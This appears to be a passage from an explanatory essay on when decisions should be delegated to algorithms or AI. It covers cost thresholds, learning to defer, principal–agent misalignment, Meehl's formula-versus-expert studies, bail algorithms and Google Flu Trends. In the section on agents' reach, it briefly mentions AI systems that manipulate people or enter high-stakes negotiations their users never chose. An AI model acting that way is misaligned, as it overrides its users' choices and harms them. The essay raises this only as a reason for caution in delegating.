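### Where the assumptions fail

A single value of *L* is often too crude, because different errors cost different amounts. In the earlier bank example, which uses invented figures, a program that wrongly blocks 100 payments loses £1,000, at £10 each, while one that wrongly allows ten thefts loses £2,000. Designers can account for this by multiplying the number of errors of each kind by the cost of that kind and adding up the results. They already treat errors unequally in practice. Dhar noted that engineers tune spam filters so that they hardly ever block real messages, even though this lets some spam through.

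It may also matter who made the mistake. Suppose a clerk's errors cost £10,000 each, but the program's cost £20,000 because employees take longer to notice them. The clerk's average cost is still £104 per case, including her time, so the program breaks even at an error rate of 104/20,000, or 0.52%. That is about half her error rate. The conclusion that a system need only match the person therefore depends on their mistakes being equally harmful.

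The rule also relies on averages. In a paper on quantitative risk analysis for the Hoover Institution, Paté-Cornell says that multiplying probability by consequence doesn't measure risk sufficiently, because a risk-averse person gives extreme outcomes more weight than the average does. The bank that feared a £30 million fault was risk-averse in this way. It could use the rule for ordinary errors and separately limit the largest loss that a single fault can cause.

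Another problem is that the bank has to know *p*. Suppose it tries the program on 1,000 old cases and finds ten errors. The best estimate of the error rate is 1%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%, even if the new cases are just like the old ones. As with the flood wall, the decision depends on whether the threshold falls inside the range. If an error costs £100, the whole range is below the 5% threshold and the bank should delegate. If an error costs £10,000, the threshold of 1.04% falls inside the range, so the bank can't tell from the rule whether to delegate. Delegating would save £54 per case if the true rate is 0.5%, but lose £76 per case if it is 1.8%.

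More testing helps, but distinguishing an error rate of 1.00% from one of 1.04% would take roughly a quarter of a million cases. The bank would also need to know the clerk's error rate just as precisely, because at these stakes it makes up nearly the whole limit. The rule therefore requires the most precise information for high-stakes decisions, which tend to have the fewest records.

Someone who is willing to assign probabilities within the range can still get an answer. Expected cost rises in proportion to *p*, so she can use the average. If she thinks the possible rates average 1.1%, she should keep the clerk. Friedman and Sunstein disagreed about whether people should assign such probabilities without good evidence.

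### Chow's reject rule and the stages of a task

The idea of weighing errors against the cost of a person's time is much older than Dhar's map. In 1957 the engineer C. K. Chow worked out a rule for machines that read printed characters. The machine can either name a character or reject it, leaving it for a person to read. Chow showed that it should reject a character whenever the probability that its best guess is wrong exceeds the cost of a rejection divided by the cost of an error.

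With a rejection cost of £4 and an error cost of £100, the threshold is 4%. The machine should reject a smudged digit that it gives a 90% chance of being a 3 and a 10% chance of being an 8, but read a clean digit that it gives a 99% chance of being a 3. If the machine's probabilities are right, no other rule leads to fewer errors for the same number of rejections. Chow's threshold is *c*/*L*, without the *h*, because he gave each rejection a fixed cost and did not count the errors a person might make afterwards. The town's break-even chance of a flood was the same kind of ratio, the cost of a precaution divided by the loss it prevents.

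Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) applied similar reasoning to the parts of a task. They divided the work a machine might do into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, from not at all to fully. In diabetes care, for example, a sensor could measure a patient's blood sugar and a program could estimate her risk, while a doctor chooses the treatment and a pump delivers the insulin.

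Their tests for how far to automate each stage included how reliable the machine is and how bad a wrong outcome would be. The results can differ between stages of the same task. An error in the risk estimate may do little harm if the doctor notices it before prescribing anything, but an error by the pump affects the patient directly. A hospital might therefore accept a higher error rate from the program that estimates risk than from the one that controls the pump.

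But Parasuraman and colleagues treated reliability and cost as secondary. They wanted designers to consider first whether automation overloads the people who work with it, makes them complacent, or leaves them out of practice and unaware of what is going on. They wrote that automation changes human activity and does not merely replace it. So *h* in the delegation rule may depend on how much the bank has already delegated.

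Suppose a bank is considering a program with a 2% error rate for decisions where each error costs £10,000. The program fails because the limit is 1.04%. The bank instead automates some of the clerk's other work, and with less practice her error rate rises to 3%. The limit is now 3.04%, so the program passes. The bank then has good reason to delegate, but each case costs it £200 on average, compared with £104 before it automated her other work. Applying the rule one step at a time can therefore leave the bank worse off, even if each choice looked right when it was made.

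### Applying the rule case by case

A bank can split its cases between the program and the clerk. Suppose 900 of every 1,000 cases are ordinary and 100 are difficult. The program and the clerk each get 1% of the ordinary cases wrong. In the difficult cases, the program is wrong 21% of the time and the clerk 5%. As before, an error costs £100 and the clerk's time costs £4 per case.

| Who decides | Errors | Total cost |
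|---|---|---|
| The clerk decides everything | 14 | £5,400 |
| The program decides everything | 30 | £3,000 |
| The program decides ordinary cases, the clerk difficult ones | 14 | £1,800 |

If the bank has to treat all the cases alike, it should delegate them, since the program's overall error rate of 3% is well below the limit of 5.4%. But it does better by applying the rule to each group separately. For difficult cases the limit is 9% (5% plus 4%), but the program's error rate is 21%, so the clerk should decide them. By dividing the work, the bank makes as few errors as the clerk would alone, at a third of the cost.

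A system defers when it hands a case to a person instead of deciding it. Engineers can follow Chow and have the system defer whenever it is unsure. But the person may be even less sure. If the program has a 21% chance of being wrong about a case and the clerk has a 30% chance, the bank would pay for the clerk's time and get a higher chance of error.

In 2018 the computer scientists David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel introduced a method called learning to defer, which takes the person's errors into account as well. The engineers start with past cases that record both the right answer and what a human expert decided. They then train the system to make two choices for each case: what its own answer would be, and whether to use that answer or the expert's. During training the system incurs a penalty for every wrong final answer, whether it came from the system or from the expert,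 and a small extra penalty for each case it passes on. Engineers adjust it until the total penalty is as low as they can get it. In effect, the system learns to decide a case *x* itself if

*p*(*x*) < *h*(*x*) + *c*/*L*,

where *p*(*x*) and *h*(*x*) are the chances that the system and the expert are wrong about cases like *x*. The system can also concentrate on getting right the cases that the expert tends to get wrong, since it gains little from improving on cases that it will hand over anyway.

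*Who Should I Trust* (2023) compares two ways of guessing whether a person or an AI is more likely to be right about a particular case. One is to trust the AI whenever its confidence is above 70%. The other is to compare the AI's confidence with an estimate of how likely the person is to be right, based on a model of that person's decision-making. The estimate was rough, as the model correctly predicted only 77.5% of participants' choices on a further 20 tasks. Even so, the second method was better at picking the right party when only one was right.

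Deferral is worth little if people and machines find the same cases difficult. In the bank's example, if the clerk were also wrong about 21% of the difficult cases, passing them to her would cost £400 and prevent no errors. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) describes an experiment in which something like this seems to have happened. Participants predicted people's incomes with help from an AI, and some could see how confident it was. This helped them trust the AI when it deserved trust but hardly improved their decisions, perhaps because they and the AI tended to be wrong about the same cases. The participants were online workers with no special expertise in incomes, so experts might have complemented the AI better. Deferral also depends on the system recognising which cases are difficult, which it may fail to do when a case is unlike anything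 in its records.

### Different aims and different options

The discussion so far has assumed that the person and the system agree on what counts as an error and would face the same cases. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) dropped both assumptions. They pointed out that people often delegate to others whose aims differ from their own. For example, an investor might use a financial adviser because he knows more about investments than she does, even though he charges more than she would like.

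In the model, a principal can make a decision herself or leave it to an agent, such as an AI system. Whether she should delegate depends on how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match hers, and its reach, which is the range of options and problems open to it. She may be unsure about all three.

Herrmann and colleagues first considered universal delegation, where the principal would be willing to hand over any decision at all. If she and the agent share the same values, an earlier theorem by Dorst and colleagues shows that this is rational only if she totally trusts the agent's beliefs. Total trust has an exact meaning here. For any quantity *X* and any number *t*, if she learns that the agent expects *X* to be at least *t*, she must then expect it to be at least *t* too. In symbols,

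E<sub>principal</sub>[*X* | E<sub>agent</sub>(*X*) ≥ *t*] ≥ *t*.

A single exception is enough to make this false. Suppose she trusts the agent about everything except house prices, and whenever it expects her house to fetch at least £300,000 at auction, she expects only £280,000. Then she shouldn't let it choose between the auction and a firm offer of £300,000. If it chose the auction, she would expect to get £20,000 less than if she had taken the offer.

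If the principal and the agent may also differ in their values, the condition is even stricter. Herrmann and colleagues proved that the principal can rationally delegate every problem only if she would agree with the agent's preferences between options once she learned exactly what it believes and values. The proof assumes that the agent knows its own beliefs and values, and that the possible problems include ones whose payoffs depend on what the agent is like. If the two would still disagree about some pair of options, the principal could face a choice between them that matters only when the agent has those beliefs and values. The agent would choose wrongly by her standards, so she would do better to decide for herself.

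The requirements are much weaker for one kind of problem, as a bet on rain shows. The principal thinks there is a 50% chance of rain, and someone will offer her a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. She doesn't yet know the price. The agent shares her values and will give the chance of rain as either 60% or 40%. She believes the agent is far too cautious: when it gives 60%, rain is certain, and when it gives 40%, there will be no rain.

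She should let the agent decide whether to buy, whatever the price. The agent will always buy the ticket if it costs less than 40 cents and never if it costs more than 60, just as she would on her own. Between those prices, it buys only when rain is coming. At 50 cents, she could expect to gain nothing by deciding for herself, but the agent will gain her 50 cents half the time and lose nothing otherwise, an average gain of 25 cents.

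Yet she doesn't fully agree with the agent. Suppose the ticket costs 90 cents. If she learns that the agent puts the chance of rain at 60%, she will be sure of rain and want to buy, but the agent will refuse. This does her no harm as long as she only faces the original bet, because without the agent she would not have bought a 90-cent ticket either. But if someone offers her the ticket only on days when the agent gives 60%, she should buy it herself and gain 10 cents each time. She can therefore reasonably delegate the ordinary bet without being willing to delegate every bet about rain.

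When the agent's values differ from the principal's, she has to compare what she gains from its knowledge with what she loses from its different aims. In another of their examples, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8, or leave it shut and get nothing. On her own she should open it, for an average of 2. Bob gets to see one of the two amounts that are not in the box. If he had Alice's values, he could avoid some of the losses, and delegating to him would raise her average to about 2.33. But Bob values opening the box either 4 more than Alice does or 3 less, with equal probability, so he is sometimes too eager and sometimes too reluctant. Delegating to him gives her an average of about 1.92, slightly worse than deciding for herself. It would be worthwhile if his values were closer to hers or his information were better.

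Delegating to an agent who has more options than the principal can be worthwhile even if the agent is no wiser. Suppose that Alice and Bob reason identically and want the same things, but Alice can reach only three boxes, whose average payoff is about 0.67 if she opens the ones worth opening. Bob can reach those three and two better ones, which raises the average to 1.9. Alice should delegate to him even if he charges her a fee of 1 per box, which puts his interests at odds with hers. Herrmann and colleagues add that she should choose Bob even if he is trying to do as badly as possible for her, provided that his worst option is better for her than her best one.

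A system's greater reach can also be a reason not to delegate a decision to it. Herrmann and colleagues mention AI systems that are capable of sophisticated manipulation of people, or that get into high-stakes automated negotiations their users would never have entered. An error rate measured on a person's usual cases would not include errors in situations that arise only because the system is in charge. If a clerk's worst mistake is to approve a bad £200 payment, and her automated replacement can also move money between the bank's own accounts, the bank has to recalculate *L* before it uses the rule.

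When decisions are small and frequent, a principal can find out by trial and error whether delegating works. Herrmann and colleagues ran preliminary simulations in which a principal repeatedly chose between deciding for herself and delegating, and moved towards whichever had worked better. She generally settled on the right arrangement. But they note that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise, since a principal who makes one very large decision may not get a second try.

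## The second view: use a tested formula even where prediction is poor

Dhar's map assigns a decision to people when errors are serious and even the best system predicts poorly. Parole is one such decision. But the map doesn't include how well people predict, and the parole board may do worse than the system. If a points formula is wrong about 40% of prisoners and the board is wrong about 45%, then under the delegation rule the formula should decide, however serious each mistake is.

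Many psychologists have concluded that a formula should make the decision if it beats people in a fair test, even if it predicts poorly. They don't think low predictability is a reason to prefer human judgment, because whatever makes outcomes hard to predict is a problem for people too.

### Meehl's contest

The American psychologist Paul Meehl made the question famous in 1954 with his book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He asked whether an expert thinking the case over or a table of past results would better predict which students will do well at law school, which prisoners will reoffend, and which depressed patients will attempt suicide. Grove and Meehl later defined the two methods in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. In clinical prediction, someone considers the facts informally and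 perhaps discusses them with colleagues, while mechanical prediction uses a fixed procedure, such as an equation, to turn the facts into an answer.

Meehl limited the contest to questions with a few possible answers. Both sides had to use the same information, and he judged them by their success over many cases. He was comparing ways of combining information rather than ways of gathering it, so the formula could use a person's observations, such as a psychiatrist's rating of how agitated a patient looks. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of his work, credits him with showing that the contest was real, though some colleagues thought it artificial. For example, if the table favours releasing a prisoner and the psychiatrist doesn't, the board has to go against one of them.

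*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes the earliest comparison that Meehl found. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 facts about prisoners in Illinois, such as their age and whether they had ever held a job. He gave each man one point for every favourable fact. Only one of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

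Burgess also compared his formula with two prison psychiatrists, using the records of 1,000 men. When the psychiatrists predicted that a man would violate his parole, they were right 30% and 51% of the time, and the formula was right 51% of the time. When they predicted that he would keep to it, they were right 85% and 80% of the time, compared with 86% for the formula. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", while the formula gave a prediction for everyone. The formula was not a good predictor, since about half the men it marked as likely violators did not violate their parole, but neither psychiatrist was more accurate.

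The psychologist Gordon Allport objected to this reasoning. Even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, he wrote, a particular delinquent doesn't have an 80% chance of doing so, because the pattern of his own life makes it certain that he will or certain that he won't. The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill replied to similar arguments that if every patient is unique, a doctor's memory of earlier patients is no use either, and the doctor has no basis for choosing a treatment. Allport may be right that someone who knew all the causes could predict perfectly, but no parole board knows all of them.

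### What 136 studies found

Meehl had about twenty comparisons in 1954. In 2000, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, combined 136 studies in which both an expert and a mechanical method predicted people's health or behaviour. Mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate on average. They did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while the experts did substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate.

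Experts clearly outperformed the formula in only eight of the 136 studies, on the count most favourable to formulas. In seven of those eight, they had more information than the formula used, but extra information did not reliably help experts. They did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person, which suggests that a vivid impression can distract from duller but more useful facts. Their training and experience made little difference to the overall pattern.

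A smaller review from 2006, which Recht also reports, covered 48 predictions. Statistical methods did better on 52% of them, clinicians did better on 10%, and the two were about equal on the rest.

The typical gain is modest. In the median study, formulas are right 73% of the time and clinicians 68%, according to a 2024 article by Sunstein that the economics blog Conversable Economist quotes. In 100,000 cases, a formula with these results would make 5,000 fewer errors. These figures summarize studies of many formulas, so a hospital still has to test the one it plans to use. In the many studies where formulas and clinicians did equally well, the main reason to prefer the formula is that it costs less.

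### Why simply adding things up works

The success of formulas mostly doesn't depend on working out exactly how much each fact should count, as Dawes (1979) showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. He and Bernard Corrigan had compared several ways of combining the same facts. The numbers below are correlations between the predictions and what happened, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

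| What was predicted | Human judges | Formula copying the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to past cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades, with Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, with Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

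For the equal-weights formula, Dawes put every fact on a common scale by measuring how far each person was above or below average, in units of the typical spread, and then added the results. In an invented example, applicants to a graduate school average 650 on an entrance test, with a spread of 75, and have average grades of 3.5, with a spread of 0.2. An applicant with a test score of 750 and grades of 3.3 gets 1.33 − 1.00, or 0.33. One with 680 and 3.7 gets 0.40 + 1.00, or 1.40, and ranks higher. The formula uses no estimate of how important tests are compared with grades, and assumes only that a higher number is better on both.

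Even random weights did about as well as the formula copying the judges, provided that each fact counted in the right direction, because different sums of the same facts tend to rank people similarly. If two facts, *X* and *Y*, are unrelated and on the common scale, the sums *X* + 2*Y* and 2*X* + *Y* have a correlation of 0.80, even though they weight the facts quite differently. If *X* and *Y* have a correlation of 0.5, as test scores and grades might, the two sums have a correlation of about 0.93. Fitting the weights to past cases can even make a formula worse, because in a small sample the best weights depend partly on luck. Dawes thought it would take 15 to 20 past cases for each fact for fitted weights to beat equal ones.

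People do worse than these crude sums because, he argued, they are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In one study, doctors examined tissue from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded what they saw and rated how severe each case was. Their severity ratings did not predict how long the patients would live, but a formula that combined the features they had recorded did. In another study, 43 bank loan officers tried to identify the 30 of 60 firms that would go bankrupt, and classified 74% of the firms correctly. Ranking the firms by the ratio of their assets to their liabilities would have classified 80% correctly.

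The evidence has weak spots. The figure of 0.19 for the admissions committee, for example, comes from only 23 students. All the predictions in the table are also poor. When Dawes offered a formula with a correlation of about 0.4, against 0.2 for the committee, a dean complained that "twice nothing is nothing." Dawes squared the correlations and replied that the formula accounted for 16% of the variation between students and the committee for 4%. He added that the dean was assuming somebody could predict the other 84%. Students fall in love, or join research groups that break up, and an admissions file can't include these events because they haven't happened yet.

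### Two assessors and one file

Part of the trouble is that people disagree with each other and with themselves. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein called this unwanted variation "noise" in their 2021 book of that name, and distinguished it from bias, which is error in a consistent direction.

Suppose two assessors at a university score the same application out of 100, and one gives it 70 and the other 50. The student's later work would have justified a 60. The assessors are right on average, but only one of them will read each application, and either one would be ten points out on this one. A formula gives the file 55 every time. It is always wrong, but only by five points. Statisticians often measure accuracy by the average squared error, which divides neatly into two parts:

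average squared error = bias<sup>2</sup> + noise<sup>2</sup>.

The assessors' mean squared error is 0 + 10<sup>2</sup>, or 100, and the formula's is 5<sup>2</sup> + 0, or 25. The formula is more accurate even though it is biased and the assessors, on average, are not.

A drawback of consistency is that, if the pass mark is 58, the formula rejects every student like this one, while human assessors would admit half of them. But the university can discover that the formula is five points too low and add five, whereas no single adjustment would correct both assessors. The university could instead pay four assessors to read each file independently and average their scores. If their scores vary as much as these two, the noise term falls to 100/4, or 25, which matches the formula.

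Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein argued that organisations underestimate noise because they rarely give the same case to two people. When an insurance company gave its underwriters the same cases, executives expected the quoted premiums to differ by about 10%, but the median difference was 55%. Behavioral Scientist's *Principles for the Application of Human Intelligence*, a satirical essay that treats human beings as a risky new technology, gives more examples. Programmers' estimates of how long the same project would take differed by a median of 71%. When pathologists judged the same biopsy twice, the correlation between their first and second judgments was only 0.63.

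A correlation of 0.63 makes predictions considerably worse. If the average of many readings by one pathologist would have a correlation of 0.50 with a patient's survival, a single reading has a correlation of 0.50 × √0.63, or about 0.40. This helps explain why, in the table above, formulas that imitate judges do better than the judges themselves. Such a formula consistently weighs the facts the way the judge usually does.

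People are nevertheless most reluctant to use algorithms where outcomes are uncertain. The Association for Psychological Science's *A Cloudy Future* describes nine studies in which Berkeley Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti investigated why. They found that a small error feels much worse than none, but a large error feels only slightly worse than a moderate one. Suppose an adviser's forecasts are equally likely to be exactly right or 40 points out, and a formula is always 15 points out. The adviser's average error is 20 points, so the formula is better, but many people will choose the adviser for the chance of a perfect answer. That makes sense if only a perfect answer is worth anything, as in guessing a lottery number, but not if the size of the error matters, as in choosing a pension fund. Dietvorst and Bharti concluded that better technology won't remove the reluctance, because some outcomes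 will stay uncertain however they are predicted.

### Judges, bail and missing outcomes

Most early studies used small samples and fairly simple formulas. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues made a far larger comparison in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). After an arrest, an American judge decides whether to jail the defendant until trial or let him go home. Judges make this decision millions of times a year, and it depends on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released.

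Kleinberg and colleagues used the records of about 750,000 defendants in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained a machine-learning program, which finds patterns in past cases, on each defendant's current charge, criminal record and age, but not race. Then they tested it on defendants whose records had not been used in training. New York law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, so the main outcome was a missed court date, which the researchers counted as a crime.

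The judges had released nearly half of the defendants the program rated in the riskiest 1%, and 56% of those released missed court. In one simulation, following the program could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.

These estimates are uncertain because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if a judge had released them. For example, a judge may have jailed a man with a clean record because he made threats in the courtroom. The program, which has only his record, would release him, so the researchers have to guess how he would behave. If they assume he is like other men with clean records, they make the program look better than it is.

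Kleinberg and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing judges who differ in strictness but are assigned defendants largely by chance. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. The researchers know how all 90 behaved, so they can let the program choose ten of them to jail and compare the behaviour of the remaining 80 with that of the strict judge's 80. Everyone in both groups was actually released, so nobody has to guess how they would have behaved. The program still did better in such comparisons. The headline figures, though, come from a simulation that has to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved.

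Another worry is that judges may care about more than missed court dates and may, for instance, jail people they think are violent. The researchers checked other outcomes and found that the program could reduce every category of crime they measured, including violent crime, while also reducing racial disparities in jailing.

No court handed its decisions to this program, and judges usually see an algorithm's recommendation and can ignore it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Recommendations can also affect judges for reasons that have little to do with prediction. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. A lenient recommendation raised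 the number of lenient decisions by 50% in borderline cases. She suggests that this is because judges then take less of the blame if someone they release is later arrested for violence. A simulation that replaces judges with a program therefore doesn't show what will happen when judges only receive its recommendations.

### The limits that Sunstein accepts

Sunstein (2025), in *Imperfect Oracle*, argues for AI judgment in general on the same two grounds, that it can avoid human bias and noise. But he also holds that AI will never predict everything, because the world is full of surprises, and that knowledge includes understanding what nobody can know.

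In his 2024 article, as quoted by Conversable Economist, he accepts that accuracy gains from algorithms are often slight. He notes that algorithms are bad at predicting events that depend on a chain of earlier ones, such as whether a song becomes a hit, and that none of the 160 teams in a contest called the Fragile Families Challenge predicted well how children's lives would turn out. He also thinks it can be rational to refuse a better algorithm, since some people enjoy making their own decisions or want the responsibility. That seems a fair reason for someone choosing her own holiday, but a weaker one for a judge, whose decision affects the defendant.

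The most awkward of these limits is that a few exceptional people outperform the algorithm. Sunstein cites work suggesting that algorithms beat 90% of judges at bail decisions but lose to the best 10%, who seem to use information that the algorithm lacks. A court could do better than the algorithm by giving those judges all the cases, if it could identify them from their past results and they had the time. Most defendants can't choose their judge, however, and the blog's author writes that he would prefer the algorithm if someone he loved faced a bail hearing and he didn't know who the judge would be.

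### Broken legs

Meehl himself gave the best-known example of a person who knows better than the formula. A table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows this will put the chance that he goes at nearly zero, while the table still gives 90% because its maker didn't think to include broken legs.

Meehl accepted that people can notice such facts, but he argued that they far too often think they have noticed one when they haven't. In 1989 he, Dawes and the psychologist David Faust wrote that when clinicians are free to depart from a formula, they overturn more of its correct predictions than its wrong ones.

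An officer who overrides a formula can easily make its results worse. Suppose a formula answers a yes-or-no question about 100 prisoners and is right about 80. An officer reverses ten of its answers. If his choices are no better than random, he will on average correct two mistakes and introduce eight, leaving only 74 right answers. To break even, five of his ten reversals must correct mistakes. He therefore has to find cases in which the formula is wrong at least half the time, although it is wrong only a fifth of the time overall. A leg in plaster easily meets that standard, but a firm handshake at a parole interview probably doesn't, even if the officer finds it just as convincing.

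Meehl proposed recording how often a clinician is right when he insists that a patient is different, and ignoring him if he does worse than the table. "Always the actuary will have the final word", he wrote. If the record shows that some type of exception is reliable, the organisation can add it to the formula. Dawes thought that exceptions could also be unfair. A university that admits a low-scoring applicant because of some special talent has to reject a higher-scoring one, who might have an equally impressive talent that nobody looked for.

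Keeping score of exceptions works only when there are enough of them to judge. A parole officer may overrule a formula fifty times in a few years, but a chemical plant operator may overrule the control program only twice in a career. Two cases are too few to show whether the operator used good judgment or got lucky, and the formula has no better record in such situations.

### The thing measured and the thing wanted

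Recht accepts Meehl's results but calls the contest "a rigged game". His argument is mathematical. Take 100 prisoners with identical records, 30 of whom will reoffend. A forecaster who has only those records can't tell the prisoners apart, so he must give them all the same probability, *p*. One common way to score him is by the average squared gap between his forecast and what happens, counting a new crime as 1 and none as 0. His score is

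0.3(1 − *p*)<sup>2</sup> + 0.7*p*<sup>2</sup>,

and lower is better. The lowest possible score is 0.21, at *p* = 0.3, which is simply the group's rate of reoffending. A table of past cases supplies roughly that number if the future resembles the past. An expert with the same information can at best equal it. Once everyone agrees to judge forecasts by their average score, Recht argues, it is hardly surprising that statistics wins.

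This explains why the finding is so consistent, but doesn't by itself count against using formulas. If a parole board wants as few wrong predictions as possible, it should welcome a method that is bound to make few. The argument matters more if the score leaves out something the board cares about. Boards want to prevent crime, for example, but their records show arrests. If police patrol one district more heavily, its residents will be arrested more often for the same behaviour, and a formula will rate them as more dangerous.

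Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan developed this objection in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2024). They criticised systems that use machine learning to predict what individuals will do and decide how to treat them accordingly. These systems predict whatever is in the data, which may be a poor substitute for what the decision-maker wants. Even an accurate prediction may lead to a bad decision, since a court can know who is likely to miss a hearing without knowing what would help them attend. They write, in a sentence Recht quotes, that treating pretrial risk as a prediction problem doesn't "help us discover better interventions".

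A well-known case from American hospitals supports the point about substitutes. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a program that chose patients for extra care. The hospitals wanted to know who was ill, but the program predicted how much each patient's treatment would cost. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white ones, the program treated Black patients as less in need, even though it may have predicted costs very well.

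The best reply is that people rely on substitutes too, and theirs are harder to find. An admissions officer who looks for "promise" may really be responding to confidence or a familiar accent, and there is no written rule to check. Obermeyer's group could identify the fault because the program had an explicit target. When they retrained it to predict a mixture of costs and health, most of the disparity disappeared. Dawes gave a related answer to critics who said his studies measured only short-term results, such as grades. He agreed that the findings might differ for something more profound, but saw no reason to expect experts to catch up over longer periods. He added that critics had had 25 years to produce an example.

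His answer is less convincing when nobody can measure the profound thing, because then neither side can give an example. It also doesn't address the complaint about interventions. Alissa Fishbane, Aurelie Ouss and Anuj Shah found that missed court dates fell by about a fifth when New York City sent text-message reminders to people with summonses for minor offences, and nobody had to predict who would forget.

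## The third view: automate only in stable, well-defined situations

Most of the formulas that beat parole boards and admissions committees were tested on people much like those in the records used to build them. If the police change whom they arrest, or a university changes what it teaches, a formula's past accuracy may be a poor guide to its accuracy next year. According to the third view, people should therefore automate a decision only if its rules are clear and the relevant conditions stay much as they were when the system was built.

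The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues in *One Data Point Can Beat Big Data*, a Behavioral Scientist extract from one of his books, that complex algorithms work best in well-defined, stable situations with plenty of data. He calls this the stable-world principle. Chess qualifies because its rules define every legal move and don't change during a game. Face recognition is a less perfect fit because faces do change, though slowly. An epidemic of a new disease doesn't qualify, because the virus and people's behaviour can both change within weeks.

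Economic forecasts give the principle some support. William Sherden, a business consultant, compared economists' forecasts with those of simple rules. The economists did better than the rules on very steady quantities, such as government spending, and worse on volatile ones, such as interest rates. Economists and rules did about equally well on the growth of national output, whose volatility falls in between.

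### Google Flu Trends and the latest number

Gigerenzer's main example is Google Flu Trends, which Google launched in 2008 to estimate how many Americans were seeing a doctor about flu. People with a fever often search for their symptoms, so Google hoped to detect an outbreak sooner than the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the public health agency that collects doctors' reports. Its engineers went through 50 million search terms, tried 450 million models and chose one that used 45 terms. On data from 2007 and 2008 that they had not used to build the model, its estimates had a correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures.

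Google's model, trained on earlier years when flu came in winter, missed the swine flu outbreak in the spring of 2009. Google then increased the number of search terms in the model to about 160. Between August 2011 and September 2013, the new version overestimated flu visits in 100 of 108 weeks, sometimes by more than half. Google revised the model twice more and shut it down in 2015.

In *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (2022), Katsikopoulos, Şimşek, Gigerenzer and a fourth researcher compared Flu Trends with a rule that anyone could apply. The rule predicts that this week's share of doctor visits for flu will equal the share in the CDC's latest weekly report. They called it the recency heuristic. A heuristic is a simple rule that deliberately ignores some of the available information.

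The comparison covered every week for which Flu Trends had published an estimate, from 18 March 2007 to 9 August 2015. The mean absolute error, which is the average size of the weekly error in either direction, was 0.38 percentage points for Flu Trends and 0.20 for the recency rule. Flu accounted for about 1.8% of visits on average, so in a typical week Flu Trends might have forecast 2.2% and the rule 2.0%.

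One objection to the test is that the CDC revises its figures, and a forecaster on a Friday has only the first version. Katsikopoulos and colleagues repeated the test with the first versions, for the weeks where they could get them. The gap narrowed slightly, with an error of 0.42 for Flu Trends and 0.27 for the recency rule. They also tried predicting the same share as a year earlier. The error was much larger, at 0.73, because one flu year can be very different from the next.

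The result is solid but narrow. The recency rule needs the CDC's reports, so it wouldn't work in a country without a similar agency, where a system based on searches might be most valuable. Its estimates also lag every rise and fall by a week, and it can't help a manufacturer decide in spring how much vaccine to make for winter. In 2014 David Lazer and colleagues found that combining Flu Trends with the CDC's recent reports gave better estimates than using either alone. The searches contained useful information, but Google had relied on them too much.

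### Why a flexible model can do worse

A forecaster can sometimes do better by ignoring data, partly because a flexible model can go wrong in two ways. It can be biased, like the university's formula, or its forecasts can vary from one sample of data to another, which statisticians call variance. Variance takes the place of the assessors' noise, so the average squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, leaving aside randomness that no model could predict.

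Suppose a clinic wants to forecast its flu patients. The underlying level rises by one patient a week, but each weekly count has a random error with a standard deviation of one patient. If the clinic uses the latest count as its forecast for next week, the forecast has a bias of 1 because it misses the rise, and a variance of 1 because it includes the random error in that count. The average squared error is 1<sup>2</sup> + 1, or 2.

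A more sophisticated clerk extends a line through the last two counts. If the counts are *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>, her forecast is 2*x*<sub>2</sub> − *x*<sub>1</sub>. This forecast has no bias because it allows for the rise, but it doubles the random error in the latest count and also includes the error in the one before, so its variance is 2<sup>2</sup> + 1<sup>2</sup>, or 5. Although she is right that there is a trend, she forecasts worse than someone who ignores it. With these random errors, her method is better only if the level changes by more than two patients a week.

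More data would help her, as long as the trend continues. A line fitted to ten weekly counts has a variance of only about 0.47. But suppose that after ten weeks the epidemic peaks, and the level falls by one patient instead of rising by one.

| Average squared error | Repeat the latest count | Line through two counts | Line through ten counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rise continues | 2 | 5 | 0.47 |
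| The rise turns into a fall | 2 | 9 | 4.47 |

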